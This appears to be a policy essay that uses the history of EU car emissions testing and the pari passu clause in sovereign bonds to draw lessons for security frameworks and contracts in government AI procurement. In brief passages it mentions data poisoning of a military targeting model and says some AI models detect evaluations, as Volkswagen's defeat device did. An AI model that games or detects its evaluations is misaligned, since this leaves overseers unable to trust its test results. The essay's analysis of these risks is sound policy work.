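Section 1513 of the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the defence department to write a security framework for the AI it buys. Section 1533 separately covers how well AI models perform. *CMMC For AI* (Ferraro, 2026) explains that the security framework must be "an extension or augmentation" of existing defence cybersecurity programmes, including CMMC. The framework covers source code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The department must then amend DFARS or take similar action so that contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for it follow the framework.

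The department could use the existing system for AI without inventing new arrangements, because contractors already know the clause, report scores and pass duties to their suppliers. CSET's *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* draws on the same experience to recommend outside auditors for AI suppliers, with audits reserved for riskier systems and final approval left to the government. Restricting audits would also ease a shortage of assessors, which could be worse for AI because assessors would need to understand machine learning as well as network security.

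But NIST wrote SP 800-171 to keep information confidential, and some attacks on AI don't involve stealing anything. The framework must address data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from. If someone added 500 mislabelled pictures of vehicles to a public collection, and a contractor used it to train a targeting model, the contractor could have a perfect score of 110 and still deliver a model that mistakes ambulances for troop carriers. The department will have to write new requirements for such attacks, and those requirements may become outdated faster than rules about passwords.

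Congress also told the department to weigh the security benefits against the downside of slowing AI development. Basumallik and colleagues expect the department to favour speed, because it declared in its January 2026 AI strategy that "speed wins". They want Congress to check whether the department takes risks such as tampering seriously in its analysis.

The law sets no deadline for putting the framework into effect. It required a status update to the congressional defence committees by 16 June 2026, but it is unclear whether the department delivered one. On 13 July, the department suspended Phase II of CMMC, the programme that the framework is supposed to extend. CMMC took almost six years to get from its founding statute to its first binding phase. At the same pace, the AI requirements would reach contracts in late 2031. Most suppliers could then be certifying their own AI security, unless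 the department restores outside assessments by that time.

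## Car emissions tests: a precise measure that stopped measuring

European carmakers have less freedom than most American defence contractors, who grade their own security. Carmakers can't sell a new model until an approval authority accepts the results of a laboratory test that prescribes the car's speed second by second. The test gives an exact figure for carbon dioxide (CO2) in grams per kilometre. But under the test the EU relied on until 2017, the gap between that figure and what cars emitted on the road kept growing.

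### The old test and its allowances

The New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) had an urban part dating from 1970 and a faster part that regulators added in the early 1990s. A car on rollers covered 11 kilometres in just under 20 minutes, averaging 34 km/h. It took 26 seconds to reach 50 km/h, and held the cycle's top speed of 120 km/h for ten seconds. Because every car followed the same sequence of speeds, a laboratory in Spain could repeat a result from Germany, and buyers could compare models.

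The rules for setting up the test were looser than the script, and carmakers could lawfully use them to lower the result. Laboratories simulated a car's mass in steps, so a car of 1,310 kg ran as if it weighed 1,360 kg, while one of 1,300 kg ran as if it weighed 1,250 kg. Removing 10 kg could take 110 kg off the simulated mass. Optional extras such as a sunroof didn't count towards the car's mass. Carmakers set the resistance of the rollers by measuring how quickly the car slowed when coasting on a track, and they could choose easy-rolling tyres with worn tread, a smooth surface and a warm, still day.

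The laboratory could be at any temperature from 20 to 30°C, and a warm engine burns less fuel. Makers could also charge the battery fully beforehand, so the engine used little fuel to recharge it, and could then declare a figure up to 4% below the measured one. These small allowances compounded. If five allowances each cut the figure by 4%, the official figure would be about 82% (0.96^5) of what it would otherwise have been, and the car would use 23% more fuel than its label indicated.

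All of this was legal, unlike the software that Volkswagen admitted to in 2015, which detected the laboratory test and turned up a diesel car's pollution controls. Some AI models now similarly detect when they are being evaluated.

### Twenty years of fuel receipts

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, began measuring the gap between cars' official and real-world CO2 emissions in 2012. Its first report used records of 28,000 cars from Spritmonitor.de, a German website where drivers log their fuel use. The sixth update, *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019), covered about 1.3 million cars from 15 sources in eight countries, including company fuel cards, magazine road tests and a household survey. In 2001, new cars emitted about 8% more CO2 on the road than their official figures. The gap reached 40% in 2016 and was 39% in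 2017.

People who log their fuel aren't a random sample, but the Spritmonitor results closely matched those of a German household panel designed to be representative. The size of the gap also depends on how people drive. When a Spanish car website lowered its top test speed and started its tests later, in heavier traffic, the gap shrank by an average of 18 percentage points for the 20 cars it had tested both ways. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single figure. The gap grew in all 15 sources, and Tietge and colleagues found that changes in driving behaviour couldn't explain the increase.

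A reader can convert an official figure by adding the gap. The average new car in 2017 officially used 5.1 litres per 100 km:

5.1 × 1.39 = 7.1 litres per 100 km

Over 15,000 km a year, the car would use about 1,063 litres instead of 765. At €1.30 a litre, the extra 298 litres would cost the owner about €390.

The gap between official and real emissions widened faster after the EU introduced mandatory CO2 targets, backed by fines, in 2009. The official average had been falling by about 1% a year, and the rate then rose to about 3%. Between 2001 and 2017 the official average fell by 30%, from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre, but the ICCT's estimate of real emissions fell by only 10%. The gap tended to jump when carmakers redesigned a model and had to test it again. Studies cited by Tietge and colleagues attributed more than a third of the gap to the resistance settings and more than half to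 laboratory tolerances. A carmaker that didn't use these allowances would have had to spend more on engineering to meet the same target. AI benchmarks similarly become less reliable measures once developers have a reason to optimize for the score.

### A better test and a generous conversion

A UN working group began preparing a replacement in late 2007, and governments adopted it in March 2014. The EU applied the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP) to new models from September 2017 and to all new cars a year later. The whole process took almost ten years, or closer to five if counted from the ICCT's first report.

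| | NEDC | WLTP |
|---|---|---|
| Distance and time | 11 km in 20 minutes | 23 km in 30 minutes |
| Average and top speed | 34 and 120 km/h | 47 and 131 km/h |
| Mass | In steps, without optional extras | Calculated for each car, with its extras |
| Temperature | 20–30°C | 23°C, with a correction to 14°C in the EU |
| Battery | Could start full | Makers must correct for the charge used |
| Air conditioning | Off | Off |

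The drafters had evidently learned from the old test. A recital in the EU's rules, published on EUR-Lex, says that any test needs some tolerance but that carmakers should not exploit it, and calls for a method to cancel out the tolerance's effect on the results.

The new test matched real driving much more closely. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) used drivers' logs to show that cars registered in 2018 emitted 30% more than their NEDC figures and about 8% more than their WLTP figures. Changing the test therefore raised the official figures by about a fifth (1.30 ÷ 1.08 = 1.20) without any change in what the cars emitted.

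The EU's CO2 target for new cars, 95 grams per kilometre, was an NEDC figure, so officials had to convert it. They used each maker's own cars from 2020, which had a figure from both systems. Suppose a maker with a target of 95 averaged 100 grams on the NEDC and 120 on the WLTP. Its new target would be:

120 × 95 ÷ 100 = 114 grams

If the maker raised its WLTP average to 130 grams, its target would rise to 123.5. A later cut of 15% would leave it with a limit of 105 grams instead of 97. Only the NEDC figure counted towards a fine in 2020, so a high WLTP figure did the maker little harm at the time and made its future targets easier to meet.

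The campaign group Transport & Environment (T&E), an opponent of the industry, predicted this in *Ending the cheating and collusion*, which estimated that an extra 10 grams would wipe out more than half of the fuel savings expected from the rules up to 2025. In 2018 the European Commission found that makers were indeed declaring WLTP values about 4.5% higher, on average, than those they had measured. EU legislators responded by basing the 2025 and 2030 targets on measured values. A maker could no longer gain an easier 2025 target by declaring a higher number, but it could still prepare its cars less carefully for a test in which it wanted a high result. It is hard to say how much makers gained, because nobody knows what each car would have scored if its maker had not cared about the result.

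### What the fuel meters show

Since 2021, new cars with combustion engines have had to carry meters that record their fuel use and distance travelled. Díaz and colleagues analysed data from 7.8 million cars. Petrol and diesel cars first registered in 2021, including hybrids that can't be plugged in, emitted 18% more CO2 than their official WLTP figures. For those registered in 2023, the gap was 19%. The sample covered 41% of such cars from 2021 but only 13% from 2023, so the later figure is less certain.

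When the ICCT used drivers' logs to estimate a gap of 14% for 2022, the carmakers' association ACEA objected that this data "is not fully representative" and that the meters were the only official source, as reported in e-mc2.gr's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*. ACEA was right about the logs, but they had understated the gap, which was 18% for that year according to the meters. Company cars probably explain much of the difference. They make up around 60% of new registrations in Europe but are scarce on Spritmonitor, and their drivers have less reason to save fuel.

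Measured by the drivers' logs alone, the WLTP gap grew from 8% in 2018 to 12% in 2023. Carmakers may have been learning to optimise for the new test, but their incentive to report high WLTP values also ended after 2020, which would have widened the gap by itself.

### Plug-in hybrids and an assumption about drivers

A plug-in hybrid has a battery that the owner can charge from the mains and an engine for when the battery runs down. Laboratory tests can measure emissions in both modes, but not how often owners charge their cars. The official figure therefore depends on an assumed share of electric driving, which regulators call the utility factor.

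T&E compared an assumed share of about 84% with an observed 27%, according to Particle.news' *Plug-In Hybrids Emit Nearly Five Times Official Levels, Major EU Study Finds*. If a car emits 160 grams per kilometre on petrol and nothing on its battery, the two shares give very different results:

0.16 × 160 = 26 grams

0.73 × 160 = 117 grams

The fuel meters recorded even higher emissions. Plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 emitted an average of 138 grams against an official 28, and those registered in 2024 emitted 145 against 24, according to T&E's analysis as reported in The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating*. The real figures exceed 117 partly because the engine often runs when the car is supposed to be driving electrically. Díaz and colleagues, who averaged differently, found that the gap between real and official emissions grew from 265% for 2021 cars to 401%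 for 2023 cars. Hill (2026), in *Plug-in hybrids emit almost as much CO2 as petrol and diesel cars*, reported that plug-in hybrids emitted only 14% less on the road than conventional cars.

The gap can grow even if drivers' habits stay the same. The formula assumes that a car with a longer electric range is driven more on electricity, so fitting a bigger battery lowers the official figure even when the owner never plugs the car in.

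The EU adopted a correction in 2023, to take effect in two steps without changing the makers' overall CO2 targets, as Hoarau explains in *Closing the Emission Gap*. For a plug-in hybrid that can travel 80 km on its battery and emits 160 grams on petrol, the formula gives roughly these results:

| | Assumed electric share | Official CO2 per km |
|---|---|---|
| Original formula | 87% | 22 g |
| First correction, from 2025 | 59% | 66 g |
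| Second correction, due on 29 November 2026 | 38% | 99 g |

On 28 November 2026, the day before the second step was due to begin with newly approved models, the Commission proposed postponing it until 2030 for cars with an electric range of at least 80 km. The Commission said the delay would give makers "temporary short-term flexibility" and encourage longer ranges (Tuoi Tre News, *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030*, 2026). Member states and the European Parliament can still object, and a committee of national representatives is due to vote on 8 December (LeRaffl, *Good on Paper*, 2026).

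A longer range makes it easier to drive on electricity only for owners who charge their cars, and too little charging is a main cause of the gap. A maker that misses its CO2 target pays a fine of €95 per excess gram for every new car it registers. If one in five of its cars were the hybrid in the table, the delay would lower its average by 6.6 grams, which could save it about €630 in fines for every new car it registered.

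Researchers had documented the problem with plug-in hybrids by 2015, so the first correction took about ten years. If the freeze goes through, the full correction for long-range models will take about fifteen. EU law already contains a more accurate formula, and the main obstacle is what it would cost carmakers. The plug-in hybrid case is stronger evidence of lock-in than the NEDC, because the NEDC's replacement was being negotiated while the gap grew.

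### How much the revision achieved

For ordinary petrol and diesel cars, the new test was a clear improvement. Even the 19% gap measured by fuel meters is about half the peak under the NEDC, and it comes from a sample that probably represents company cars better than drivers' logs do. Makers couldn't keep selling cars under the old approvals, so the new test applied to every new car within a year or so of the first models, and contracts rarely change that quickly.

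Between 2018 and 2023, the official average emissions of all new cars fell by 28%, but Díaz and colleagues estimate that real emissions fell by only 15%. When fully electric cars are excluded, the official average fell by 16% and real emissions by only 1%. Plug-in hybrids account for much of that difference, since a maker could lower its official average by selling more of them even if their owners rarely charged them.

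The evidence against both the NEDC and the hybrid formula came from cars in use. The ICCT could document the NEDC's failure with fuel receipts, without access to a manufacturer's laboratory. The meters now cover far more cars and record ordinary journeys, which are much harder to optimise for than a fixed cycle. Manufacturers must show that the meters are accurate, but the meters aren't a completely independent check, because all the data published so far came through the manufacturers. The law also requires national authorities to test cars already on the road to verify their official figures.

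The proposed freeze shows that measurement doesn't correct a rule by itself. EU law gives the Commission until the end of 2026 to assess a mechanism that would adjust each carmaker's CO2 performance for real-world results from 2030. Díaz and colleagues argue that the data would allow the mechanism to start in 2027. Carmakers would then gain much less from doing well only in the laboratory.

An agency buying AI could recheck a sample of live decisions, which would serve the same purpose as the fuel meters. This would take more work than metering, which is automatic, because someone has to read each sampled benefits claim to judge whether the system's decision was wrong.

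## The equal-ranking clause in government bonds: how standard contract wording persists

Nobody can impose new wording on every government that sells bonds, the way the EU could impose a new emissions test on every carmaker. Governments' lawyers mostly copy the terms of earlier bonds. For more than a century they have copied a promise that a bond will rank *pari passu*, Latin for "in equal step", with the government's other debts. In 2000 a hedge fund used this clause to collect a debt in full, but most new bonds kept the old wording for another 14 years.

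### Equal rank or equal payment

When a company goes bankrupt, creditors of equal rank receive the same share of what it owes them. No court can liquidate a country, so it is unclear what an equal-ranking clause adds to a government bond. Another standard term already limits governments' ability to pledge assets to other lenders, as the legal scholars Mitu Gulati and Robert Scott point out in *A Story of Sticky Boilerplate Begins in Brussels*, the first chapter of their book on the clause.

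On one reading, the clause only bars the government from making the bond legally junior to its other debts, so the government may still pay one creditor and not another. On the other reading, the clause governs payment, so a government that pays some of its creditors must pay the rest in proportion.

Suppose a government has 100 to spend on its debts this year. Most creditors have accepted a restructuring, swapping their old bonds for new ones that pay less, and are owed 100 in interest. A few holdouts refused. The government owes them 300 now, because a default under the old bonds makes the whole loan due at once.

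| | Restructured creditors | Holdouts |
|---|---|---|
| Due this year | 100 | 300 |
| Payment if the clause means equal rank | 100 | 0 |
| Payment if the clause means equal payment | 25 | 75 |

If the clause means equal rank, the creditors who refused to compromise can still sue, but a government's property is hard to seize. If it means equal payment, the 100 covers a quarter of the 400 due, so all creditors get a quarter of what they are owed and most of the money goes to the holdouts. The government would need 400 to pay the restructured creditors in full. Few creditors would accept a reduction if holding out worked this well.

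### Peru and Argentina

The hedge fund Elliott Associates held Peruvian debt and refused to join a restructuring. In September 2000 Peru was about to pay its restructured creditors through Euroclear, a clearing house in Brussels, and Elliott asked a court there to block the payment. Its expert, the law professor Andreas Lowenfeld, argued that someone who borrows from Tom, Dick and Harry can't pay Tom and Dick in full and give Harry whatever is left. The court granted the order on 26 September after hearing only Elliott's side. Peru paid Elliott in full to avoid defaulting on the restructured bonds.

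Argentina's case was much larger. It defaulted in 2001 and offered creditors new bonds in 2005 and 2010. *Pari Passu Undone*, by Argentina's lawyers at Cleary Gottlieb, says creditors exchanged more than 90% of the debt for bonds worth 25% to 35% of the original value. Argentina also passed the "Lock Law", which prohibited the government from reopening the 2005 offer to the holdouts.

The equal-ranking clause in Argentina's old bonds had an unusual second sentence, which promised that the country's "payment obligations" under the bonds would rank at least equally with its other foreign debt. *Argentina's (not so) unusual pari passu clause* (2012), a post on the blog Credit Slips, called this a fairly significant addition to the standard clause, but noted that it can be hard to tell whether such variations are deliberate or accidental. The holdouts, led by the fund NML Capital, relied mainly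 on this second sentence.

A New York judge accepted their argument in 2011. The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit agreed in October 2012 that Argentina had ranked its obligations to the holdouts below those to the restructured creditors, according to Justia's *NML Capital, Ltd. v. The Republic of Argentina* (2012). The court's *NML Capital, Ltd. v. Republic of Argentina* (2013) then approved a payment formula like the one in the table. Whenever Argentina paid the restructured creditors a percentage of what was due to them, it had to pay the plaintiffs the same percentage of what they were due. Paying one interest instalment in full would therefore have required Argentina to pay the plaintiffs all of their roughly $1.33 billion.

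Argentina's lawyer had told the court that the country "would not voluntarily obey". But the order also covered the trustee bank and the clearing systems that handled Argentina's payments, so the country could not easily pay its other creditors while disobeying it. In June 2014 the Supreme Court declined to hear Argentina's appeal, which left the ruling in place (Clifford Chance, *Sovereign pari passu clauses*, 2014). Argentina defaulted on the restructured bonds at the end of July.

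A new government repealed the Lock Law and settled with many holdouts, and the judge lifted the order on 22 April 2016, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Sovereign Debt Litigation* (2016). In a later case, *White Hawthorne*, the same judge held that paying other creditors but not the holdouts did not by itself breach the clause. Clifford Chance's *Sovereign pari passu clauses* (2017) quotes him calling the previous government's conduct "ancient history".

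The courts therefore never adopted equal payment as the general meaning of the clause. The appeals court had said in 2013 that its decision did not control all such clauses, and it relied heavily on Argentina's "extraordinary behavior". Still, a lawyer drafting a bond in 2012 couldn't know how widely the ruling would apply, and could have removed most of the risk by adding one sentence.

### Why lawyers kept the clause

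Gulati and Scott (2012), in *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction*, asked why lawyers hadn't added that sentence after the Brussels ruling. According to the abstract, over 90% of the contracts issued after the ruling contained no attempt to clarify the wording. Possible causes are hard to test statistically because there was no change to correlate with them. Gulati and Scott therefore compared data on bond contracts with what lawyers told them in over two hundred interviews.

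The title comes from a lawyer's description of his firm's software. A junior associate enters the type of bond and borrower, and the program generates a contract in three and a half minutes. According to a review in Jotwell, most of the practitioners could not coherently explain the clause's origin, purpose or meaning. Some thought it was a relic from when governments promised particular taxes to particular lenders. Others thought lawyers had copied it from corporate documents without noticing that it made no sense for a country.

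Lawyers kept the clause even after they knew it was risky, which ignorance of its purpose doesn't explain. Some told Gulati and Scott that correcting it could endanger older bonds, because a court might infer that the uncorrected wording meant what Elliott said it did. Others feared that investors would demand a higher return on a bond with unfamiliar terms.

Gulati and Scott checked such explanations against theory, case law and bond prices, and concluded that no existing theory explained their findings. They put more weight on the economics of large law firms, which need to complete many transactions and give individual lawyers little reason to improve a standard form.

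Invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose a partner spends 20 hours clarifying the clause, mostly persuading the borrower and its banks, at a cost to the firm of $20,000. If one bond in 1,000 leads to a dispute costing $50 million, the change saves an average of $50,000 per bond. The change is worth making overall, but the firm loses $20,000 because the saving goes to the client, perhaps 15 years later, and rival firms can copy the new sentence for free.

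The other side of the deal may not insist on a correction either. *Contractual Landmines* (Scott, Choi and Gulati, 2024) explains that in the bond market, the borrower's lawyers write most of the contract. The investment banks nominally represent the future bondholders, but they care more about selling the bonds than about a default that may never happen.

The law-firm explanation is plausible but not settled. *Dysfunction in Contract Drafting* (2014), an article by a drafting specialist, disputed both the causes and the remedy that Gulati and Scott proposed. Interviews are also limited evidence, because lawyers may not know why they follow a habit. When Scott and colleagues later interviewed 31 experts about other faulty bond terms, the answers didn't produce a coherent, testable explanation.

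### The 2014 model clause

The International Capital Market Association (ICMA), a trade body for the bond market, published its first standard version of the clause on 29 August 2014, after consulting its members on the plan in December 2013. ICMA's *Standard Pari Passu Provision for the Terms and Conditions of Sovereign Notes* (2014) keeps the Latin phrase "pari passu" but adds that the borrower has "no obligation to effect equal or rateable payment(s)" and need not pay its other foreign debts as a condition of paying this one. A court would find it very hard to read an equal-payment duty into that wording.

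The International Monetary Fund (IMF) endorsed the change in October 2014. By the time Kazakhstan sold $2.5 billion of bonds on the new terms, 10% of the sovereign bonds issued that year had a clarified clause, according to GlobalCapital's *Kazakh CAC adoption heralds new era for sovereign debt restructuring*. A public endorsement like this may matter more than the quality of the new text. *Revising Boilerplate* (Choi, Scott and Gulati, 2019) found that industry-wide events were key to changing standard terms, because they show each lawyer that others are likely to change too.

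*Fourth Progress Report on Inclusion of Enhanced Contractual Provisions* (Liu, DeLong and colleagues, 2019) found that 86.9% of international sovereign bonds issued between October 2014 and October 2018, by value, had the revised clause. Some of the others may have kept the old wording for good reason, since lawyers advising on English-law bonds told the IMF that English courts were unlikely to follow the New York reading.

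The IMF's figures for later years, and for the stock of old bonds, track a related reform, enhanced collective action clauses. These clauses let a large majority of bondholders impose a restructuring on the rest. The older clauses typically required a separate vote for each bond issue. If approval took 75%, a fund could block the restructuring of a $400 million issue by buying just over $100 million of it. When the holders of all the affected issues vote together and the issues total $10 billion, the fund needs more than $2.5 billion of the bonds.

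Borrowers usually adopt the voting and ranking reforms as a package. Of the bonds with enhanced voting clauses in the 2014–2018 data, 93% also had the revised ranking clause. The voting figures are therefore a good but imperfect guide to how many bonds still have the old ranking wording:

| Date | Outstanding bonds with enhanced voting clauses |
|---|---|
| September 2017 | 27% |
| October 2018 | 39% |
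| June 2020 | About 50% |
| June 2025 | About 79% |

The last two figures come from the IMF's *A Stocktaking of the Current International Architecture for Resolving Sovereign Debt* (2025), which also found the enhanced clauses in 98% of new bonds issued between June 2020 and June 2025. Old bonds disappear mainly when they mature, since few governments want to pay to exchange them early. Of the 21% of outstanding bonds without the enhanced clauses, about 49% will mature by June 2035. The rest, about 11% of all bonds outstanding in 2025, will still have the old voting terms then unless governments replace them.

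Liu and colleagues observed no effect of the enhanced voting clauses on bond prices. This is some evidence that investors would not punish new wording, but most borrowers changed their terms together and with the IMF's support. Investors might have reacted worse to a government that had changed its terms alone in 2003.

### Fourteen years, or three

ICMA's model clause came 13 years and 11 months after the Brussels order. But a model clause binds nobody until a borrower uses it, and *The Black Hole Problem in Commercial Boilerplate* (Choi et al., 2017) dates the first meaningful revisions to late 2014, about 14 years after the order and about three years after the New York ruling of 2011.

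There is some case for the shorter figure, because lawyers could reasonably regard an urgent order from a Belgian court, which had heard only one side, as a mistake that New York judges wouldn't repeat. But Peru had paid in full because of the order, and the lawyers Gulati and Scott interviewed knew that the clause carried a risk of litigation. Choi et al. found that borrowers issued trillions of dollars of bonds with uncorrected wording even after the New York ruling. Better wording was easy to write, and some borrowers had already clarified theirs, so this is a strong example of lock-in.

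The 2014 reform also didn't fix the way lawyers produce these contracts. In a random sample of sovereign bonds, Scott and colleagues found 17 kinds of wording that made previously clear terms ambiguous or wrong. Some changes seemed intended to help the borrower, while others looked like mistakes. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, investors examined its bonds closely and found more than half a dozen such problems.

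### What carries over to AI contracts

Public buyers of AI also copy earlier contracts, and an official who improves a clause may get as little credit as a law-firm partner who does the same. New wording could also weaken the buyer's position under older contracts. Suppose a city replaces "effective oversight" with a requirement that an operator be able to stop the system within five seconds. A supplier with an older contract could argue that "effective oversight" never required the ability to stop the system, because otherwise the city would not have needed to change the wording. The city could reduce this risk by stating that the new clause clarifies an existing duty, although a court might not agree.

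A large government buyer has much more control over its terms than a bond issuer had. GSA made its AI clause mandatory for new contracts three weeks after releasing the final text, without waiting for other buyers. Investors value bond terms that match those of other bonds because they trade them, but nobody trades a contract for a benefits chatbot. An agency can also renegotiate with one supplier, whereas a government may need the votes of thousands of holders to amend a bond. A small city has less bargaining power, so it may depend on a shared template such as the European Commission's model clauses, much as borrowers depended on ICMA's.

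Knowing what to write is harder for AI buyers than it was for bond drafters, who only had to disclaim a duty that hardly anyone except the holdouts wanted. To fix "appropriate human oversight", an AI buyer has to add a duty. Even a buyer with the power to impose a clause must first decide how many errors an overseer should catch and who will pay to measure this.

Weak wording in AI contracts may also go unnoticed for longer. Elliott and NML had a lot to gain from studying an obscure clause, and they could argue their interpretation in court because they held the bonds. A claimant who loses a pension because a caseworker approved an AI system's mistake usually isn't a party to the contract and may never learn that it has an oversight clause.
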